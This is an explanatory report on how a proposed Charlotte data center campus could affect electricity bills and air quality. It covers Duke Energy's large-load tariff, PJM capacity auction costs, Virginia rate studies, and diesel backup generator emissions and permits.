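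### Duke's contract terms for data centers

In October, Duke, several technology companies and customer advocates agreed on a large-load tariff for projects of 50 megawatts or more. Jackson called it a "massive step forward" (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff*). Environmental groups said it fell short on some key points (Turner, 2026, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*).

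The commission revised the terms and approved them on November 16. According to EconoTimes, data centers above 100 megawatts must sign contracts for at least 15 years. Duke will bill them for at least 75 percent of the contracted demand, even if they draw less. Data centers must also help pay for equipment that Duke builds specifically for them, provide letters of credit for transmission upgrades, and put up security for a "stranded-generation charge" that they may owe when a contract ends.

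For a 300-megawatt contract, the minimum would be 225 megawatts. If the campus's highest draw was 240 megawatts, or 80 percent of capacity as in Norris's example, the minimum would not affect the bill. If tenants filled only half the buildings and the highest draw was 150 megawatts, Duke would still bill for 225 megawatts. It would have no guaranteed demand payment for the other 75 megawatts it had set aside.

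A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, so a data center could also leave after its 15-year contract with much of the plant's cost still unpaid. The stranded-generation charge is meant to cover that cost, but the commission hasn't decided how to calculate the charge or how to assign some transmission costs. The advocacy groups, which supported having a data center tariff, said the commission had put off the question of whether data centers will pay their fair share. That criticism is sound, because new plants and transmission are the largest costs at stake.

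It is unclear whether the terms will apply to PowerHouse. The developer announced in 2024 that it had secured power, two years before the tariff existed, and an earlier agreement may have different terms. Duke might also treat each building or tenant as a separate customer. If 300 megawatts were divided evenly among four or five buildings, each would have 60 to 75 megawatts, enough for the tariff but below the threshold for a 15-year contract. American Tower's 3-megawatt project on Hood Road is too small for either.

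The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved separate rules for large loads on Duke Energy Carolinas' transmission system. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and said consumer protections were inadequate across the country, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.

Duke has also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as have Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Under the pledge, large users are supposed to pay for the power and infrastructure they request whether or not they use it, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data Center Pledge*. The pledge is voluntary, so the tariff matters more, but the commission did cite the pledge when it refused the gas turbine project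 in September.

### State laws and proposals

Senate Bill 730, the proposed Ratepayer Protection Act, would put similar protections into state law. It would make data center developers pay for the grid expansions, transmission upgrades and new power plants they need, according to *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades* (Bae, 2026). *NC House panel advances data center restrictions* (Zhu, 2026) reported that an earlier version banned data centers from shifting energy costs to other customers. Such a ban would still depend on cost allocation, because the commission would have to decide which costs a data center had caused before it could determine whether any had been shifted.

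Another part of the legislation could raise electricity bills, even if its data center rules saved households money. It would stop Duke from retiring coal or gas plants until the company had permission to build a new nuclear plant. Democrats who supported rules for data centers argued that keeping the remaining coal plants open would cost customers more, according to WHQR's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026). Republican supporters pointed to the rolling blackouts of Christmas Eve 2022 as a reason to keep the plants.

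The House passed the bill 69–44 on June 3. At the end of June it was in the Senate's rules committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026). In August the City of Charlotte still described it as proposed. Bae's report describes the bill's requirements as applying to future data centers, so PowerHouse might be exempt even if the bill became law.

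Senate Bill 266 became law in July 2025, when the legislature overrode Stein's veto. Among other things, it changed how Duke's fuel costs are divided among groups of customers. Stein had argued that families would pay more so that industry could pay less. If he is right, data centers could benefit along with factories, because fuel is a large part of the cost of serving a customer that runs day and night. Whether data centers benefit depends largely on how the commission classifies them now that they have their own tariff.

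The legislature has also considered ending the sales tax exemption for electricity that data centers use. According to the city's August slides, the change was in the state budget for fiscal 2027 and would apply to purchases made once the budget became law. It had not yet taken effect in August.

Ending the exemption could raise about $13 million a year from PowerHouse. That is North Carolina's usual 7 percent electricity tax applied to about $184 million of electricity, which is what PowerHouse would use in a year if it ran at its full 300 megawatts and paid an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax would go to the government, not Duke, so it would lower electricity bills only if lawmakers chose to spend it that way.

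## What price data and studies show about data centers and bills

Between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices generally rose less in states where electricity use grew than in states where it shrank. But in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, data centers added about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026, according to the region's market monitor. That is about $11 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Both findings can be right because utilities had spare capacity for most of the earlier period and PJM is now short of power plants.

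Neither finding measures Charlotte bills. The closest comparison is Virginia, where the legislature's auditors forecast in 2024 that data centers would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

### Retail prices in states with growing demand

The main evidence that growing demand can lower electricity prices comes from a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compared price changes across states from 2019 to 2024. It used statistical models to separate the effect of growing demand from other influences, including natural gas prices, solar and wind power, storms and wildfires. Prices tended to fall after inflation in states where demand grew and to rise in states where it shrank. The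 likely reason is that utilities in states with growing demand could spread the cost of existing plants and lines over more sales.

The study covers growth of every kind, including new factories and new residents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. Low prices may also cause some of the growth, since companies that use a lot of power look for places where it is cheap.

A state's average price can also fall without anyone's bill going down. Suppose a state sells 100 million megawatt-hours a year at an average of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new data centers buy another 10 million at 7 cents. The average drops to about 11.5 cents, even if every household pays what it did before.

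LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the lab's earlier data through 2025. The consulting firm E3 wrote in May, in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), that the lab had found a similar pattern "except in the PJM region". E3 has worked for data center companies, so its mention of an exception that doesn't help them is fairly good evidence. E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper which found that, in a subset of US counties, rates rose slightly on average after the first data center arrived. That finding is closer to the question in Charlotte than a comparison of total demand, although E3 cautions that it doesn't settle the effect of today's large clusters.

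Rhodium Group, a research firm, also finds that growing demand is associated with lower prices nationally. But it says proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM and contributed to a shortage of grid equipment.

The national pattern could reverse as demand grows faster. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that US electricity use rose from 3,813 billion kilowatt-hours in 2019 to 4,051 billion in 2025, or about 1 percent a year. It cites a federal forecast of more than 4,230 billion in 2027, or growth of about 2.2 percent a year. Faster growth is more likely to use up the spare capacity that lets new customers lower bills, and to force utilities to build costlier new plants.

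Retail prices also lag behind costs. PJM held its first high-priced auction in July 2024, but the charges didn't begin until June 2025, after the period that Wiser and colleagues studied. Similarly, a regulated utility can spend years building a plant before its full cost reaches bills.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Utilities and retail suppliers in its region pay for electricity and for capacity, which is a commitment from power plants to be available when the grid needs them.

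PJM buys most of this capacity by auction, normally three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand and works out how much capacity it needs, including a reserve. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. All accepted sellers in an area get the same price, set where supply meets demand. Customers can also sell a commitment to cut their use when supplies are short.

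A shortage raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including from plants that would have run anyway. In July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts for the year beginning June 2028, at $325 per megawatt per day. Over 365 days, that comes to $16.4 billion. At the price for the year beginning June 2024, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion.

The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The data center estimates come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) and earlier reports by Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor that checks whether PJM's markets work competitively.

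| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 21,470 MW |

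The monitor calculates the data center amounts by comparing the actual charges with what they would have been if PJM's forecast had left out all existing and planned data centers. Over the four auctions from 2025 on, the difference is $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all charges. Data centers pay part of that themselves, since they buy capacity too.

The estimated cost fell by about a third over the four auctions, while the data center demand in the forecast nearly tripled. A price cap, which PJM applied to the last three auctions, probably explains much of this. Utility Dive reported that the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand leaves PJM short of capacity instead of raising the price. In July, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, a gap less than a third the size of the data center demand in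 its forecast.

Most of the capacity cost that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers is for ones that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. For the three auctions before July 2026, the monitor attributed $21.3 billion to forecast demand beyond that of existing data centers, according to Utility Dive. Including existing data centers raised the total to $23.1 billion (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Customers could therefore pay for capacity to serve data centers that open late or never open.

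In November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone an auction planned for December until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, wants data centers to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction. Under the current rules, a company could pay its whole capacity bill and still raise the price for everyone else. Bowring said technology companies can't keep the White House pledge to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers under these rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

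SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the power and data center industries, puts more of the blame on PJM. Its report *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This estimate can't simply be added to the monitor's or subtracted from it, because some of the same dollars may appear in both. If PJM overstates how much capacity it needs, data centers push up the price more than they otherwise would. The monitor's figures show what data centers cost under PJM's actual rules, and better rules might have made the same demand cheaper to serve.

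### From the auction to a monthly bill

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The monitor estimates that it would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centers on capacity charges, a difference of $11.11 before the totals are rounded. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (one megawatt-hour) a month would pay about $11 more a month if its supplier passed on the average cost. In its slides, the monitor calls this a 9.7 percent increase, but 9.7 percent is the difference as a share of the $114.50 total. The increase from $103.40 is 10.7 percent.

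The figure for January through July was slightly lower, at $10.48, according to Utility Dive (2026). In June, PJM began charging for a new auction year in which the monitor's estimate for data centers was smaller, and high electricity use in July spread the cost over more megawatt-hours, so the drop doesn't mean that data centers were using less power.

For some households, the true effect may be more than $11. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy prices or transmission charges. Households also tend to use a larger share of their power at peak times than steady industrial customers do, so they may pay more for capacity per kilowatt-hour. But a household with a fixed-price contract may not pay the increase right away, and a utility that owns power plants can use their auction revenue to offset its own capacity costs.

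Energy accounted for most of the recent increase in wholesale costs, rather than data centers' effect on capacity charges. It made up $23.47 of the $38.34 per megawatt-hour increase from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Wholesale costs were highest in January, when they averaged $191. In Pennsylvania, the average household price for electricity supply rose 15 percent in 2026, largely because of wholesale energy costs, according to the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026). Data centers may have raised energy costs by adding to demand, but the monitor's $11 figure doesn't measure that effect.

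Changes in retail prices over a few months are even harder to interpret. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *JCR Report on Residential Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) found that average household prices generally rose across the PJM region from January to May 2026. Some increase is normal at that time of year because households use less power in spring, which spreads their fixed monthly charges over fewer kilowatt-hours.

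### Why the $11 does not apply to Charlotte

Duke Energy Carolinas is not part of PJM, although Dominion's territory in northeastern North Carolina is. Duke owns most of the plants that serve Charlotte and charges regulated rates based on their cost, so a shortage doesn't allow it to charge more for an old plant whose costs haven't changed. Much of the increase in PJM came from old plants, which received the same higher auction price as new ones.

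If Duke had to build for a data center that didn't pay the full cost, Charlotte bills would probably rise more slowly than in PJM but stay higher for longer. PJM's capacity price can fall at the next auction, whereas Duke's customers may pay for a new gas plant over decades.

PJM's prices could also affect Charlotte indirectly by raising the price of the power Duke buys from neighboring utilities in extreme cold, but the monitor's estimate doesn't measure that increase.

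### Virginia's forecast and what has happened since

Virginia has more in common with Charlotte than most of PJM does, because its largest utility, Dominion Energy, owns power plants and charges rates set by a state commission. But Dominion also belongs to PJM, so its customers, unlike Duke's in Charlotte, are exposed to PJM's capacity auctions.

Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (December 2024) that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates then in force, but that their growth would probably raise other customers' bills. Without constraints on that growth, the state's power demand could double within ten years. Dominion households would then pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, according to Axios' *The data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025). *The Rising Cost of Power*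 (2025), a post by the advocacy group Clean Virginia, drew on the same audit for a figure of $23 within five years.

These were forecasts of the extra cost of generation and transmission, before inflation. They depended on how many data centers opened, what Dominion built for them and how regulators divided the cost.

Dominion's rates have gone up since then. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month paid $149.92 in July 2025, according to Cardinal News. In November 2025 regulators approved monthly increases of $11.24 for 2026 and $2.36 for 2027, a total of $13.60. Dominion had asked for $19.57, which included capacity costs but not fuel, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025). Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* put the 2026 increase at $16, perhaps because it counted charges that the rate case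 left out.

The $13.60 increase covers all of Dominion's rising costs, including those unrelated to data centers, while JLARC estimated only the part due to data centers. So although $13.60 is close to the bottom of JLARC's range, it doesn't show that the forecast came true 13 years early.

An analysis of proposed legislation to charge more of Dominion's costs to its largest customers gives a better indication. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026), sent in February about Senate Bill 253, described a plan that would assign those customers the net cost of the capacity Dominion buys in PJM's auctions and make one other change. Real Radio 804, citing the commission's analysis, reported that what appears to be the same measure would cut a $170 household bill by $5.54 a month and raise the largest users' bills by 15 percent.

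The legislation would move that $5.54 of the monthly household bill to very large users. The figure isn't an estimate of what data centers caused, since Dominion would need to buy some capacity without them. But it shows that how regulators divide costs can change a household's bill by several dollars a month, even if the utility's total costs stay the same.

Virginia has approved a separate rate class for customers that need 25 megawatts or more, starting January 1, 2027, according to WYDaily's *SCC Creates New Class for Large-Scale Energy Users* (2025). The increases approved so far therefore came before this rate class, the main change meant to protect other customers from data center costs.

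### Do data centers pay their own way?

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that households are subsidizing data centers. They reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings for ways a utility could shift costs from one group of customers to another.

Special contracts can shift a data center's costs to other customers. A utility that wants to attract a data center may offer it a low price, often on confidential terms, and then ask regulators to let it recover the shortfall from everyone else. Transmission charges can shift costs too. PJM spreads the cost of some large lines over several states, so a household in one state may help pay for a line that serves data centers in another. Martin and Peskoe also warn that data centers that buy directly from an existing power plant may avoid charges for a grid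 they still rely on.

Martin and Peskoe's argument about special contracts could apply to Duke because it doesn't depend on a capacity market, although Duke's new large-load tariff makes the terms more standard. Their argument about PJM's transmission charges is less relevant to Charlotte. They show that utilities have the means and the motive to shift costs, but they don't estimate how much the average household pays as a result.

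Studies done for data center companies have reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2025 study that Amazon paid for, E3 found that Amazon's data centers brought in more revenue than they cost to serve. E3's *The Load Factor Effect* (2026), written for the data center developer CloudHQ, examined Dominion's past rates.

For the CloudHQ study, E3 estimated what Dominion's rates would have been if data center demand had not grown more than expected. It removed the gas capacity, transmission and solar power that Dominion would not have needed, then reallocated the remaining costs among households, businesses and other customers based on their energy use and peak demand. Without the extra data center demand, Dominion would have had lower costs but also fewer sales over which to spread them.

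E3 repeated the calculation with low, middle and high values for each uncertain input, which produced more than 2,000 scenarios. In 98 percent of them, household rates were lower with the extra data center demand. In E3's middle case, data centers saved the average customer $2 a month.

The 98 percent is the share of E3's scenarios in which data centers lowered bills, not the probability that they did. Many scenarios differ by only an input or two, so if E3 underestimated how much Dominion spent because of data centers, it could have made the same mistake in most of them. CloudHQ also has a financial interest in the answer. Even so, the result is plausible, because it fits both JLARC's finding that data centers were covering their costs in 2024 and the national pattern that Wiser and colleagues found.

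E3 also did the modeling behind JLARC's forecast. The firm found a small saving in Dominion's past rates when working for a developer, and a future increase of $14 to $37 a month when working for the state's auditors. The client may have influenced the questions E3 asked, but the results don't conflict, because data centers could have helped pay for plants that Dominion already had and still raise bills once it has to build many more.

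Charlotte's situation is closer to the one in the JLARC forecast. Duke has few data centers on its system now and plans thousands of megawatts of new gas plants, so a $2 saving in Dominion's past rates is weak evidence that PowerHouse will lower bills in Charlotte. JLARC's $14 to $37 forecast doesn't apply directly to Charlotte either, because it reflects Virginia's much larger data center industry.

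## How much diesel backup generators emit

Residents also raised diesel exhaust at the May 26 hearing, WSOC-TV reported. At full power, 300 megawatts of standard diesel generators would emit about 1.9 tonnes of nitrogen oxides an hour. But backup generators rarely run, and 10 hours of testing a year would emit about 19 tonnes. In 2023, Virginia's data centers emitted only 7 percent of what their permits allowed. But emergency orders issued in 2026 could make generators run more often, including in Charlotte.

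No Mecklenburg County air permit or application for PowerHouse or Digital Realty's campus appears to be public, so the number, size and type of their generators are unknown. Permits from elsewhere are the best guide to their emissions.

### Why data centers have diesels and when they run them

Data centers serve customers such as banks and hospitals, which expect no downtime. According to JLARC, nearly all data centers in Virginia use diesel generators for backup, and operators want enough capacity to get through an outage lasting days. The average site has permits for 54 generators, typically of one to three megawatts each. PowerHouse would need 100 three-megawatt generators to cover 300 megawatts, plus any spares.

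Operators told JLARC that they usually run each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours in a longer annual test, a total of 3 to 10 hours a year. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of data centers' effects on public health, reports that maintenance often takes 10 to 20 hours a year.

Outages add little to emissions in most years. Most operators reported no more than two minor outages per site over two years, and nearly all of those lasted between one and five hours. Generators can also run when the grid is short of power, which is harder to predict.

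Diesel exhaust contains fine particles (PM2.5) and nitrogen oxides, gases that can harm the lungs and help form ozone and more PM2.5. PM2.5 contributes to heart and lung disease, and researchers have found harm even at levels below the federal air standard.

### What 300 megawatts of generators would emit

The federal Tier 2 standard limits large diesel generators to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour, and nearly all of that is nitrogen oxides. The Tier 4 standard limits nitrogen oxides to 0.67 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 90 percent less.

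Running 300 megawatts of generators for an hour produces 300,000 kilowatt-hours. At 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, that emits 1.92 tonnes. The table shows the hourly rates multiplied by different running times.

| Hours a year at 300 MW | What the hours represent | Tier 2, tonnes | Tier 4, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low end of testing | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | High end of testing in JLARC's account | 19 | 2 |
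| 20 | High end of testing in Han, Wu and colleagues' account | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | Federal allowance for some non-emergency uses | 96 | 10 |
| 100 | Federal limit on testing and non-emergency use combined | 192 | 20 |
| 500 | Default for estimating a generator's worst case | 960 | 100 |

The testing rows are probably too high for Tier 2, since operators may test generators at less than full power. They may be too low for Tier 4, because many of these cleaner engines use a catalyst that has to heat up before it works well, and a 10-minute test could end before the catalyst is hot. JLARC describes the 90 percent reduction as one achieved over long runs.

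Diesel generators emit much less fine particulate matter. At 300 megawatts, the Tier 2 limit of 0.2 grams of particulate matter per kilowatt-hour allows 60 kilograms an hour, or 0.6 tonnes over 10 hours. The Tier 4 limit of 0.03 grams allows 9 kilograms an hour.

The campus would emit 1.9 tonnes in an hour only if all its generators ran at once, which would happen only in an outage or a grid emergency. Operators normally stagger their tests, and one three-megawatt Tier 2 generator at full power emits about 19 kilograms an hour.

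PowerHouse's generators could be Tier 2 or Tier 4. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* reports that about 8,000 of Virginia's 9,000 generators are Tier 2. But larger or newer data centers often use engines that comply with Tier 4, according to slides from Pennsylvania's environmental regulator (Pennsylvania DEP, 2025). Tier 2 generators are still cheaper and easier to get. Companies applied to install another 980 megawatts of generators under the old standards before a new clean air law took effect in Virginia, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*.

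### What comparable permits allow

The closest recent example is Amazon's data center campus near Hamlet, in Richmond County, North Carolina. In August 2026, NCDEQ (2026), the state's environmental regulator, issued a permit for 588 emergency engines there. The draft had covered 592 and capped nitrogen oxides at 249.9 tons a year, with potential emissions of 97.88 tons of PM2.5, according to NCLCV's *Technical Comments Opposing Amazon's and Duke Energy's Draft Permits* (2026). (Permits use short tons, each about 0.907 tonnes.)

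A much smaller site in Lenoir, owned by Tapaha Dynamics, has almost the same cap. *Review of Application 1400204.24A* (Braswell, 2025) lists 120 diesel generators and a limit of 250 tons at the time of the state's permit review. The caps are similar because federal rules require a fuller review for a new site that could emit 250 tons or more a year, and companies accept a lower limit to avoid it. Such a cap is therefore a poor guide to how much a data center will pollute or how large it is.

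A 250-ton cap would let PowerHouse run Tier 2 engines at full power for about 118 hours (just under five days), or Tier 4 engines for more than 1,100 hours. Without a cap, regulators could assume 500 hours a year, the default in EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. Tier 2 engines would emit about 1,060 tons in that time, over four times the threshold, so the developer would have a strong reason to accept a cap.

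Some permits also limit fuel. A data center in Fulton County, Georgia, proposed to burn no more than 927,643 gallons of diesel a year to stay under 99 tons of nitrogen oxides, according to Georgia EPD, the state's air regulator. Its 26 generators total 74 megawatts and would burn roughly 5,400 gallons an hour at full power, so the fuel would last about 170 hours. The two limits work out to about 7 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which suggests 6.4 grams is reasonable for uncontrolled engines.

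In Richmond County, the main dispute was over who controls the engines. Duke Energy received a separate permit for 57 diesel generators that will power Amazon's campus until it has a grid connection. The draft permit allowed them to emit 39.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Adding Amazon's 249.9 tons brings the total to 289.8, over the 250-ton threshold. Rives and Bennett (2026) of S&P Global reported that the Southern Environmental Law Center and nearly 40 other groups argued that the state should treat all the generators as one source.

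NCDEQ replied that Amazon and Duke control different engines for different purposes, and that a combined permit could allow higher total emissions. The second point is sound, because a company that goes through the fuller review no longer has to stay under 250 tons. But that review can require better controls and more analysis of local air quality. The groups reasonably objected to splitting the permits, since Duke's engines exist only to serve Amazon.

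Amazon says its controls will cut nitrogen oxides by at least 90 percent and particulates by 70 percent. Duke's draft limits suggest how much such equipment can help. They allow 39.9 tons from up to 6.06 million gallons of diesel, about one-sixteenth as much per gallon as the Georgia permit allows. The engines still have to meet those limits.

### Permitted and actual emissions

The Lenoir site has emitted far less than its permit allows:

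| Year | Nitrogen oxides, tons | Share of the 250-ton cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.21 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 3.06 | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 3.49 | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 9.91 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 20.51 | 8.2% |

Emissions were highest in 2023, at 18.6 tonnes, close to the 19 tonnes calculated for running 300 megawatts of Tier 2 generators for 10 hours. The 2023 total was nearly seven times the 2020 total, so low emissions in one year do not reliably predict low emissions in the next.

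The company calculates "actual" emissions from how long and how hard each engine runs, using the manufacturer's emission rates, rather than measuring them at the smokestack. The estimates should be accurate enough to distinguish 20 tons from 250, but they would miss an engine that pollutes more than its manufacturer expects. In May 2025 the state let the site add 43 generators, totaling about 111 megawatts, without raising the cap.

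Virginia's records cover many more sites. According to JLARC, the industry as a whole emitted 7 percent of what its permits allowed in 2023, mostly from maintenance. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University examined 138 data centers in Northern Virginia and found that emissions were 4 to 7 percent of permitted levels, depending on the pollutant, but some sites emitted 30 percent or more of their limits, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. An industry average could therefore badly understate the exhaust near a particular campus.

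JLARC says data centers produce less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions from all sources, including cars. The university's figure of 11 percent is compatible with this because it is a share of emissions from stationary sources, such as power plants.

The two also agree on the worst case. JLARC calculated that if every data center in the region reached its limit, they would emit over 9,000 tons, about half of what all sources there usually emit in a year. The university's figure is 33 percent of the regional total. These figures describe the same increase, because an addition equal to half the usual total makes up one-third of the new total.

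Regional totals can hide local differences. *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026) describes emissions from individual data centers as minor, but it found that some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers already have at least as much exposure as neighborhoods near a Dominion power station. This finding is based on reported emissions and maps, not air samples.

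Air monitoring could settle the question, but little of it is done close to data centers. Virginia's monitors measure regional air quality and don't capture local effects well, according to JLARC. The state had just begun a three-year study of generator emissions in Northern Virginia when JLARC reported in December 2024, so full results are unlikely before late 2027. In Richmond County, the nearest air monitor is about 30 miles from Amazon's site.

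### When federal rules let generators run

Federal rules don't limit how long an emergency generator can run during an emergency. Outside emergencies, they allow up to 100 hours a year, mostly for testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those hours can be used for certain non-emergency purposes, including some that earn the owner money.

In May 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained how data centers could use those 50 hours to support the grid. EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025) says the generators can run for this purpose only when the local grid operator calls on them to prevent problems, such as overloaded lines, that could cut off power in the area. EPA gave Duke Energy's PowerShare Mandatory 50 program as an example.

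The explanation made clear that Duke's program qualified for the 50 hours already allowed under the rules, and EPA (2025) announced that it was also "evaluating more substantive changes". If PowerHouse joined such a program and used all 50 hours at full power, Tier 2 generators would emit 96 tonnes, five times as much as in 10 hours of testing.

The larger change came through emergency orders in 2026. On January 26, the US Department of Energy authorized Duke to have data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before or during the most severe grid alert, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that the department extended the order as the cold continued. Duke asked for another order on September 3, and DOE's *Order No. 202-26-43* (2026) again covered backup generators in Duke's Carolinas territory, which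 includes Charlotte. The orders don't show that any data center there ran its generators.

EPA treats running generators under the spring and summer orders as emergency use, which has no time limit and doesn't count toward the 50 hours. Under the Federal Power Act, actions needed to comply with such an order also don't count as violations of environmental law, so a yearly cap in tons might not stop the generators from running. Generating 300 megawatts for three days would emit 138 tonnes with Tier 2 engines and 14 with Tier 4.

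The City of Charlotte is considering a rule that would allow fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies or testing, though the city can't change air quality requirements without state or federal authorization. The rule could stop a data center from joining Duke's program. It probably wouldn't stop generators from running under a federal emergency order.

### How studies turn emissions into health costs

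The best-known estimate of data centers' health costs comes from a study by Han, Wu and colleagues, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*. The study used COBRA, an EPA screening model. From the tons emitted in each county, COBRA estimates how far the pollution spreads and how much it raises particle and ozone concentrations elsewhere. It then applies results from health research to estimate additional deaths, asthma symptoms and other illnesses, and assigns each a dollar value.

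The researchers assumed that Virginia's backup generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. On that assumption, they estimated that the emissions would cause 13 to 19 deaths a year nationwide and health costs of $220 million to $300 million. If the generators emitted the full permitted amount, the health costs would be $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion.

The estimated cost rises almost in proportion to the assumed emissions. Using JLARC's 7 percent instead of 10 percent would lower it to about $154 million to $210 million, and using 4 percent would lower it to $88 million to $120 million. The estimates in the billions are for a year in which every generator reaches its limit, which no published record shows happening.

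Power plants account for most of the more than $20 billion in health costs that the study estimates US data centers could cause in 2028. For 2023, the study estimates $6.16 billion in health damage from generating electricity for data centers, 12 times the $510 million from backup generators. The generator figure is less certain outside Virginia because the researchers applied Virginia's emissions per megawatt-hour to other states.

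Similarly, a rough calculation suggests that generating PowerHouse's electricity would emit about nine times as much nitrogen oxides in a year as 20 hours of Tier 2 generator testing. The power plants would emit about 340 tonnes a year if the campus averaged 216 megawatts and they emitted 0.18 kilograms per megawatt-hour. That rate comes from a study of the Memphis area and may not fit Duke's system. Residents near the campus would still breathe more of the generator exhaust than people living far away.

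Han, Wu and colleagues caution against using their results to support or oppose a specific project. Their model gives average effects by county and can't estimate the effects on someone living beside a row of generators.

A study of one Virginia site shows the same problem with permitted emissions. Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Finds On-Site Power at Virginia Data Center Could Result in* (2026) put health damage from Vantage's gas-fired power system at $53 million to $99 million a year. A response posted by Virginia DEQ, the state regulator, objected that the study used the maximum emissions the permit allowed, and that tests in September 2024 had found much lower hourly emissions. The objection is a reason to question the size of the estimate, but it doesn't show that the damage is negligible.

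### The gas turbines near Memphis

The turbines that power xAI's data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, have become a common example of data center pollution, although press accounts of Charlotte's May hearing don't quote anyone naming the company. The turbines are a poor comparison for backup diesel generators because they supply main power and run day after day.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the Colossus 2 data center of the company now called SpaceXAI. The turbines' total capacity had reached about 1,500 megawatts by May 2026. Satellite readings from April to July showed that nitrogen dioxide in the air column within five kilometers was about 50% higher than in the two previous years. The increase was the most unusual among 656 US urban locations, and it grew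 as the company added turbines.

The researchers used equipment records and emission rates to estimate that the turbines emitted an average of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1,900 tonnes over a full year. They estimated that these emissions would cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or 8.5 using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. Neither figure includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly.

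At full power, 300 megawatts of Tier 2 diesel backup generators would emit nearly nine times as much per hour as the whole Southaven fleet did on average. But they would have to run for about 990 hours, or 41 days, to match the fleet's annual total. Ten hours of testing would emit 1 percent of that total.

Catalytic controls also made a large difference in Southaven, where turbines without them produced about 78 percent of the electricity and 98 percent of the nitrogen oxides. Mississippi let the company run the fleet as temporary equipment without a normal construction or operating permit. A federal rule that took effect in January 2026 also created a category for temporary turbines, according to EPA (2026), but it doesn't apply to diesel engines.

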